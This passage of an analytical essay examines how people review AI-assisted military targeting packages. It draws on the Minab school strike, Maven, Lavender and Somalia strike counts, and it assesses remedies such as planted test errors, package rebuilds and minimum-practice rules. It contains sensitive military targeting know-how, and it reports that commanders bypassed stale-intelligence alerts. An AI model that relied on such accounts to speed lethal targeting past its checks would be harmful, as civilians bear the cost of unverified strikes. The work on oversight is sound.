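Investigators who study only mistaken strikes cannot tell whether skipping the sources made mistakes more likely. Suppose a targeting cell approves 1,000 packages, ten of them lead to mistaken strikes, and in nine of those ten the reviewer never opened the sources. If reviewers skipped the sources in 900 of the 1,000 packages, the mistake rate is 1 percent both for packages whose sources were skipped (9 of 900) and for the rest (1 of 100), so opening the sources made no difference. If they skipped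 the sources in only 300 packages, the rates are 3 percent (9 of 300) and about 0.14 percent (1 of 700), and skipping is associated with 21 times the risk.

The Royal Majesty's second officer said it was not his practice to check GPS against Loran-C. He had presumably skipped that check on earlier voyages that ended safely. The NTSB cited a study in which poor knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 of 100 marine casualties, but that figure means little without knowing how many safe voyages had crews who knew their equipment just as poorly.

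Official success rates can miss errors. Hamre told the committee that the system for locating targets had worked 99.9 percent of the time, which is about right if the embassy was the only failure among more than 900 targets. A government can complain when its embassy is bombed, but a strike on the wrong office or warehouse might never be counted as an error.

These investigations also do not show that manual work would have been safer. Ships ran aground long before GPS. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of the missiles caused damage. A slower, more manual system might have avoided hitting the two aircraft but let a missile through.

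Another difficulty is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how an event ended to overestimate how easily others could have foreseen it. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what they had trained to do. It helps to ask whether an act would have been wrong even if it had caused no harm. Telling the captain about a buoy one has not seen would still have been wrong, as would aiming bombs with a method meant for rough navigation. It is much less clear that the director was wrong not to abort the missile.

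A prediction made before an accident avoids this bias, so it is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. Hawley had warned about Patriot's automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything". However, this account comes from Hawley himself, and nobody has counted the similar warnings that were not followed by accidents.

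These reports also don't independently confirm the laboratory research, because investigators in both cases used ideas from that research to interpret the evidence. The NTSB cited the 1993 experiment on missed engine failures to explain why the ship's officers had monitored so poorly. The general who commissioned Hawley's study had already described the crews as having an "absolute trust in automation".

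*Machine Failing* (2024) offers another explanation for the same cases. It uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, among others, to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. Both explanations may be right, but one suggests preparing crews better and the other suggests designing better systems.

Targeting cells that use agents could collect the evidence that accident investigators lack. If an agent logs every package the same way, whether or not the strike goes wrong, researchers could randomly sample uneventful approvals and find out what the reviewers checked.

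## Evidence from AI targeting systems in use

No military is known to have published such a sample of its approvals. Public knowledge of AI targeting systems in use comes from officials' claims, journalists' anonymous sources and death tolls. Nearly all of it concerns decision-support systems rather than agents that assemble whole packages. Much of the recent evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

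### What people still do

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials on the usual American procedure for choosing and reviewing targets. Thousands of people gather intelligence and study satellite pictures to build long target lists before a war starts. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains the list for its region, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can use computer-vision software to compare pictures taken at different times. The officials' account doesn't establish that anyone followed this procedure in February 2026.

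According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief said in March that in the Iran campaign, Maven merged data into one map, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target, and generated attack plans with routes and munitions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which ran inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

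Many of the "suggested" targets were probably selected from sites already on file. Albergotti's sources said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites came from lists that people had compiled over decades. A reviewer in this campaign may therefore have received an old, human-made record with a new machine recommendation added.

### Twenty people and two thousand

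According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, had not gone especially well.

The claim concerns only the Army's process for artillery and missile fire. Planning air strikes is a separate and much more complicated job that still takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco discuss it as something AI could speed up in future. The claim also compares only the number of people in each group, not how many targets each group got wrong. It is unclear whether either number includes the people who maintain the national databases, on whom both groups would have depended.

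No public list shows which manual steps AI targeting systems have eliminated. Based on Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's account of what such systems do, these may include typing the same data into a second system, formatting and sending orders, finding a unit within range, and matching reports from different sensors. People probably lose little understanding when they no longer do the first three, but matching reports is how an analyst finds conflicting records.

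A rough calculation suggests that the saving went beyond clerical work. If the two groups handled equal workloads, a job that took 100 hours of staff time in 2003 took one hour in 2022. By Drew Cukor's estimate, about 97 of the original 100 hours would have been spent gathering data, so automating all of that would still leave three hours of analysis. The corps would also have had to cut two-thirds of that analysis or hand it to the software. Cukor's figures are loose and the workloads were probably not equal, so this is only a reason to suspect that Maven reduced analysis as well as data gathering.

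### The pace of the Iran campaign

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's strikes came to an average of about one target every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long each review took, because many people can review targets at once and can start before the strikes begin.

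The time available for each review depends on the number of reviewers, which no public source gives. For illustration, the table assumes 20 reviewers on duty round the clock, which would take about 60 people in eight-hour shifts. It also assumes that American reviewers checked every target and did nothing else.

| Work to be done | Minutes per review |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 targets, one review each, within 24 hours | 29 |
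| The same targets, reviewed over 48 hours | 58 |
| The same targets within 24 hours, with three reviews each | 10 |
| The other 12,000 targets over the next 29 days, one review each | 70 |

Doubling the number of reviewers would double the time available for each package. Rejections reduce that time, because reviewers also have to read the packages they reject. If they rejected one in five, they would have to read 1,250 packages to approve 1,000, and the time per package would fall from 29 minutes to 23. Spending a full hour on every first-day target would require about 42 reviewers on duty, and spending an eight-hour working day on each target would require about 333.

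In half an hour, a reviewer could open a recent satellite image if one existed, but could not request and receive a new one. So the pace alone doesn't prove that people approved targets without reading the packages. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review packages, but he gave no figure.

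### Reviews lasting seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers reviewing targets in Gaza had spent as little as 20 seconds on each person whom the Lavender system marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. Its sources were unnamed intelligence officers.

The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the account. There is no public log of review times that could settle the matter. Both accounts might be true, but of different units or stages of approval.

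If the figure of 20 seconds per review is right, lack of time may not be the main reason the reviews were so short. One officer described handling dozens of targets a day, but even 60 reviews of 20 seconds would take only 20 minutes of a shift. An officer who reviews that quickly may have concluded that looking longer was pointless. That would be deference to the system, which would fit poorly with the Israeli experiment that found no automation bias, although that experiment did not test weeks of wartime use.

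### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, examined alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the AI system Maven reached a base used by American special forces there (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). At that stage Maven was computer vision software that picked out people and vehicles in drone footage. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, which come from Airwars's own records.

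| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher death rate per strike accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of harmful strikes could easily be due to chance. If the shares correspond to 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.28.

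Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that air strikes rose sharply after the declaration. Shabibi also acknowledges that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors. US Africa Command attributed the increase to Somali forces getting better at gathering information that led to targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).

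A fairer comparison would be between the nine months from March 2017, when the rules were already looser but Maven had not arrived, and the months after it did. Africa Command's own totals offer only limited evidence, but they rose from 35 strikes in 2017 to 47 in 2018, a much smaller increase than the one between Airwars's two periods. Even the fairer comparison would not show which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

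The analysis weakens the claim that AI made targeting in Somalia safer, since the counts show no sign of greater safety. It is weak evidence that AI made targeting more dangerous, and it does not measure what reviewers knew.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria that is more relevant to that question. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and their friend Barakat lost an arm. Barakat later said that all three were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If he was telling the truth, the software improved perception, the first level of situation awareness, but nobody reached the second level, which required working out who was in the vehicle.

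Early Maven models were about 60 percent accurate at identifying objects in images, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to an Air Force Times report on Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. These figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of current models.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has still not released its findings, so the account below rests largely on unnamed officials.

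The American target database still listed a military site where the school stood. The land had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and satellite pictures from 2013 show a single site. Within three years, a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A 2018 picture shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter article on Bloomberg's investigation.

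In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note did not reach it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office criticised the replacement programme in 2020. Similarly, in Belgrade in 1999, the embassy's correct address was in a report outside the database.

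On Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon cut its civilian harm prevention staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Erfan reports that CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site before the strike.

The software in which analysts develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Sources quoted in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. They said this decision contributed directly to the strike. It is unclear whether CENTCOM asked outside agencies to vet the target, which is optional under military doctrine. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping that vetting on the first day of a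 campaign would be unthinkable.

Maven recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, according to Bloomberg's sources as relayed by EconoTimes. The sources also said that some CENTCOM staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. According to Erfan's summary, some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

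The military had evidence almost at once that a missile had struck the school, an official told the Associated Press (2026). Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment that normally follows a strike. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered the third stage by early July. In that stage, analysts usually review all the satellite images and other intelligence to establish what happened. One US official said that an independent investigation had replaced this stage, while another source said that both could have gone ahead together. CENTCOM received the investigators' report in April and restricted access to the interviews, although commanders who were still ordering strikes could have learned from them. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased.

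Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. According to Cohen, the people choosing the next day's targets after Minab could not learn what had gone wrong with the previous ones.

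### People, data or AI

The first reports mostly blamed people and records. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* cited a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said in March that CENTCOM had used coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the mistake was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources went further and blamed humans rather than AI. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search or a closer look at the pictures could have revealed the school, which also appeared in Iranian business listings.

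Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. It listed over-reliance on AI alongside old intelligence, old pictures and staff cuts. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" is stronger than the findings he reports. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

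The March and September accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in a database, the software recommended a target from it, and people approved the recommendation. Albergotti's sources were right that software could have found the school. But the software in use either didn't look in the right places or didn't report what it found, and some of its users seem to have assumed it would do both. An agent that queried only the official database would have missed the school the same way the invented agent missed the bakery.

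The sources also have interests to protect. Officials can spread responsibility over many years by blaming a decades-old database, or draw attention away from the commanders who bypassed the warnings by blaming Maven. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its flaws. According to Erfan, the company later enabled Maven to re-review intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people had missed.

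### A career that had already withered

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

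If Shanahan is right, American targeting skill declined before AI agents could have affected it. Analysts supporting counterterrorism strikes often follow one person for days or weeks, so they get little practice keeping thousands of records on fixed sites up to date. If a test found weak skills among targeting staff in 2026, researchers therefore could not attribute them to AI without earlier scores for comparison. The shortage of targeteers also makes agents more attractive, since an understaffed command cannot easily go back to building every package by hand.

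The Minab case is also a reason for caution about the older way of working, because the people who reviewed the building several times and left its entry unchanged did so without an AI agent.

### Which explanation fits Minab

The mistake almost certainly would not have happened without old data. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have been taken off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. But the old entry can't fully explain the mistake, because the software warned that such entries were old. Commanders who bypassed those warnings could have known that the intelligence was unreliable, even if they did not know the site was a school.

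Haste explains the skipped verification better than it explains the entry, which had been wrong for about a decade. Skipping verification also may not have saved much time. Comparing an old picture with a recent one might take 15 minutes, so checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about ten people working round the clock for a day. The work would probably have taken longer in practice, because formal re-verification involves more than comparing pictures, and recent pictures may not have existed for every site.

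The staff cuts removed people whose job was to ask about civilians. Without sleep, one person at CENTCOM would have had less than a minute and a half for each first-day target, and the earlier team of ten would have had about 14 minutes. Even the full team could not have studied the whole list in a day. It would have had to start earlier or pick the riskiest sites, and it is unknown whether it would have picked Minab.

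Loss of situation awareness is harder to judge. Whoever approved the strike presumably didn't know about the school, and so lacked awareness in the ordinary sense. But the theory claims more narrowly that people know less because a machine did work they would otherwise have done. The analyst who examined the Minab site in 2019 noticed that it had changed, which supports the theory. However, other people reviewed the building without Maven and corrected nothing. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated records are a better example of complacency, because they seem to have left that check to the machine.

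Lost skill is the least likely reason for failing to recognise the school if anyone had opened the 2018 picture, because a non-expert can identify a football pitch and playground markings. Inexperience might still explain why nobody thought to look at it.

The military holds records that could separate these explanations.

| Record | Finding | Explanation it would favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures that reviewers opened | Nobody opened a recent one | Lack of awareness |
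| | Someone opened one and approved the target | Deference or lack of skill |
| Alerts on old entries | Reviewers raised them and commanders overruled them | Haste |
| | Someone switched them off before reviewers saw them | Missing information |
| Other targets with the same alerts | Reviewers questioned fewer of those that Maven recommended | Deference |
| Approvals later in the month, at a slower pace | Old entries passed just as often | Something other than haste |
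| Sites that the full civilian-harm team had assessed | The team regularly caught old entries | Staff cuts |

Several of these findings could be true at once, and a single strike would not show how often each problem occurs, so the whole first-day list would be more informative. The Pentagon could run one fairly easy test by applying Palantir's new checking feature to that list, using only the data that Maven held on 28 February. If the feature flagged the school, reviewers could have found the evidence in Maven. If it did not, even a careful reviewer would have had to look outside Maven, at the 2019 note or on the public internet.

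## Trials of ways to keep reviewers aware and skilled

Researchers have tested remedies in flight simulators, simulated process plants, airport checkpoints and laboratory search tasks, but not in targeting cells. Several remedies made people check more or miss less, though the experiments usually followed people for only an hour or two. Rules about the minimum practice needed to keep skills over months and years are more common than trials of whether that practice works.

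### Doing the task by hand for ten minutes

In the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment, volunteers using an automated system of constant reliability missed about two-thirds of its failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the same three tasks to test whether temporarily returning engine monitoring to people would help. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions. One group monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned to automation. In another group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard made this switch. A comparison group kept the engine task automated throughout.

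All participants detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the task manually for about a ninth of the total working time, and both detected significantly more failures afterward. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it is unclear whether the gain would last a whole shift.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists later studies in which similar schemes improved situation awareness and preserved skills. It also argues that automation should do less during quiet periods. A targeting cell could follow that advice by having reviewers build packages on slow days. Building a package takes hours, however, and reviewers may most need to do it on busy days, when nobody has time. Giving the task back only to people whose monitoring had slipped would take less time, but the cell would first have to identify them.

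### Holding back the machine's answer

Designers can also let the machine gather and organise evidence but leave the recommendation to a person. In the 2007 targeting experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, a mostly reliable aid's errors did less damage when the aid only organised information. But people can miss a better option that the machine would have correctly recommended. In Layton's second case, some pilots without an automatic suggestion missed the more efficient route. Neither experiment tested whether people would keep forming their own views after months of use. An agent that only gathers evidence can still leave out the informant's report about the warehouse.

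A less drastic option is to keep the recommendation but hide it until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues published a study of designs that make people think before they accept a machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite it as early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, but they still recommend recording the reviewer's view first, partly so that others can audit it.

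Later tests suggest that judging before seeing the advice gives only partial protection. The West Point cadets and the people with a robot adviser all judged first, and bad advice still swayed some of them. Neither study included people who saw the advice first, so the studies can't show how much the order helped.

A reviewer who has only the finished package can judge only from what the agent selected. To judge first, the reviewer would therefore need the raw reports and pictures, and enough time to read them.

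### Training with a machine that fails

Seeing a machine fail affects people more than being warned that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had 23 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. All the students heard the same warning that the aid could fail. During training, about half saw it miss two of ten faults, while the rest saw it catch all ten.

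Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The first time the aid missed a fault, 80 percent of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen it fail (p < 0.01). At the second miss, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The first group had presumably learned the same lesson from the first miss, but in a real plant that miss could have led to an accident.

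The training did not protect students against wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74 percent of them made the repair it proposed, and the two groups did about equally badly. Most of those who followed the advice had not looked up all the readings they needed to check it, but a fifth had looked up every one.

In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, the aid failed during training by giving wrong diagnoses instead of missing faults. Those students later checked diagnoses more carefully, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. A reviewer who has trained on packages with outdated pictures may therefore check every date and still not ask who works in the east wing. Training would have to include omissions as well as false statements.

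*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The drop from 80 to 18 percent suggests this is too pessimistic about missed problems, but the 74 percent who followed the wrong diagnosis support it. The failures added no training time, because both groups had the same three 20-minute practice periods. Bahner and colleagues tested the students on the day of the training, so the experiment can't show how long the lesson lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affected people's later behaviour more than trouble-free use did, which is mildly encouraging.

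### Planting threats among real bags

Many airports project prerecorded images of bombs, guns and knives onto X-rays of passengers' bags. The system records whether the screener notices the image, then immediately reveals that it was planted. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport were shown over four years. The target was to plant an image in about 2.9 percent of bags.

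Screeners who detected more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test. Detection of planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. The covert test results support using planted images to measure detection, but the study had no comparison group without them, so it does not show that planting images improves detection.

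Laboratory studies provide some evidence that planting also improves detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 68.0 percent of the targets in ordinary blocks of trials and 75.6 percent in blocks with extra trials that always contained a target. False alarms did not increase significantly. In another experiment, some students saw only one of the two letters in the extra trials, and they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that the students had begun looking for the planted letter's features rather than searching more thoroughly.

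Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less favourable result. They used students to simulate the Australian practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. They then had only one student read each image and used the time saved to add images that always contained a target. The students found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. In signal detection terms, they had lowered their threshold for reporting a target, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. A lower threshold would help a reviewer who defers to the machine, but not one who lacks information or skill.

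Feedback can work against this remedy. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which people told after every case whether they were right became more reluctant to report rare targets, apparently because the feedback confirmed how rare the targets were. Giving feedback only on planted cases, as airports do, instead leads people to expect more targets.

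It is unclear how long such gains last. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a short burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen trials. Their study and one by Becker and colleagues sustained the effect by planting enough targets that about 40 percent of all trials contained one. A targeting cell that planted errors in 3 percent of its packages would change reviewers' expectations much less.

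### Refreshers and rules on minimum practice

Catching planted errors does little to preserve the ability to build a package. Practice is the obvious remedy, but it takes time. Frank and Kluge's process-control experiment is a useful model for a targeting cell because two of its three refreshers, a test and mental rehearsal, should take less time than repeating the task. A cell that tried the same comparison should judge each refresher by whether analysts can still build a package rather than by what they remember about the work.

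Practice probably also needs feedback. Volz's students regularly calculated by hand but without feedback, and their scores fell. In medical education, by contrast, Gan and Gan report that simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills.

Regulators have mostly set minimum amounts of work. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for two professions:

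- **Reactor operators** must do the operator's job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Those who fall short have to work 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where needed.
- **Airline pilots** must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

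The reactor minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11 percent of a full-time job. Neither this minimum nor the pilots' three landings guarantees practice on difficult cases. Seven shifts may pass without a fault, and three landings don't show whether a pilot can navigate without the computer, which the pilots in Casner's study did badly. The annual test and exercises for reactor operators partly make up for this.

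Aviation also shows that unrecorded practice is hard to evaluate. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. According to Gan and Gan, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2016 that the agency had no way to ensure that pilots who relied on automation could still fly well by hand. The agency also could not easily find out how often pilots flew by hand, so it could hardly have known whether its advice had changed anything.

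Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could apply three elements of the reactor rules to people who check automated work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs, not on hours. The proposal is untested, but a targeting cell could at least record every package an analyst builds without the agent.

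### A cell that reviews 100 packages a day

Suppose a cell reviews 100 agent-assembled packages a day. Each day its managers add three packages with known errors. They also choose three real packages at random, and an analyst rebuilds each from raw sources without seeing the agent's version.

The number of planted packages needed to estimate the cell's detection rate with 95 percent confidence is

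*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the detection rate and *m* is the margin of error. The cell doesn't know *p* yet, so it should use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 97 after rounding up. At three plants a day, that takes 33 days. Halving the margin takes about four times as long.

| Plants per day | Days for a margin of 10 points | Days for a margin of 5 points |
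| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97 | 385 |
| 3 | 33 | 129 |
| 5 | 20 | 77 |
| 10 | 10 | 39 |

If reviewers caught 70 of the 99 planted errors in the first 33 days, the cell's detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 62 and 80 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall in that rate from 80 to 70 percent, the cell would need about 290 planted errors in each of two periods, and each period would last more than three months.

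Judging individual reviewers takes longer. If ten reviewers share the plants equally, each sees about one every three days and needs 324 days to reach 97. At the airport, Buser and colleagues found that they needed 93 to 189 plants per screener to separate strong screeners from weak ones with even the minimum acceptable reliability. They recommend higher reliability for scores that affect anyone's job. The cell could therefore measure its overall performance in about a month, but should not use those results to rank its staff.

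Rebuilding packages can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. At three rebuilds a day, analysts would rebuild 99 packages in 33 days. If they found no serious flaws, the cell could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 percent of its packages were seriously flawed, which could still mean three flawed packages a day. Rebuilding alone is too slow to measure how often reviewers catch flaws. If one package in 50 is flawed, analysts would find a flawed one about every 17 days, and finding 97 would take more than four years.

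The cell can also use rebuilt packages that prove sound to count how often reviewers objected needlessly. In their illustration, Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed and 100 sound cases would estimate sensitivity with a standard error of about 0.25. The cell would have nearly that many cases after 33 days. A standard error of that size is small enough to distinguish the competent reviewer in the earlier example (sensitivity 2) from the deskilled one (sensitivity 1), but too large to detect a slight decline.

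### Lost time, recognisable plants and missing hard cases

The plan takes a lot of staff time. If a review takes half an hour and a rebuild takes eight hours, the cell's 100 daily reviews take 50 hours. Three plants add an hour and a half and three rebuilds add 24 hours, so the daily workload rises by about half, not counting the time to prepare the plants. Reviewers may also slow down. In one of Chen and Howe's experiments, people took 23 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when there were many plants, compared with about 14 seconds under double reading.

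Rebuilding one package a day instead of three would limit the increase in workload to 19 percent. Ten analysts would still rebuild about nine packages each per quarter, or 72 hours of practice, which is more than the reactor minimum. But the cell would learn less about unknown errors, because even if 33 rebuilds in 33 days found no flaws, they could only rule out a flaw rate above about 9 percent. Commanders may also cancel the rebuilds when time is short, as they reportedly bypassed the alerts on old intelligence before the Minab strike. To guard against this, the cell could accept fewer packages before it cuts any rebuilds.

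Reviewers might learn to recognise planted test items. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 professional screeners and 600 planted images from their airport. In about one image in six, the threat looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers estimated that without such clues screeners would have missed 12.8 percent of the planted threats instead of 11.7 percent. Easy images distorted the results much more, as the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out bags with little in them.

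A targeting cell should therefore worry more about planted errors that are too easy to catch than about ones that look fake. It could put an error into a copy of a database and have the agent build the package from that copy, so that the error appears in the agent's usual style. It could also reuse real errors that analysts find while rebuilding packages, and replace the planted errors regularly. The software must withdraw any package containing a planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided on it, because a package that reached the planners could lead to a real strike.

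Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors but warn that monitoring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to evaluate people. Reviewers who feared for their jobs might object to every doubtful package to avoid missing a planted error. Counting objections to sound packages would reveal this. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or retraining.

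Managers can plant only errors that someone has thought of, and this limit is the hardest to remove. The students in Becker's experiment got no better at finding the letter that was never planted, and the engineering students learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail. Past investigations can supply some harder cases, such as an embassy that had moved or a school that a fence had separated from a military base. Rebuilding packages will uncover other errors if the sources contain the evidence. If no source mentions the bakery, an analyst who rebuilds the warehouse package will probably miss it too, unless they notice the vans and ask for a new picture.
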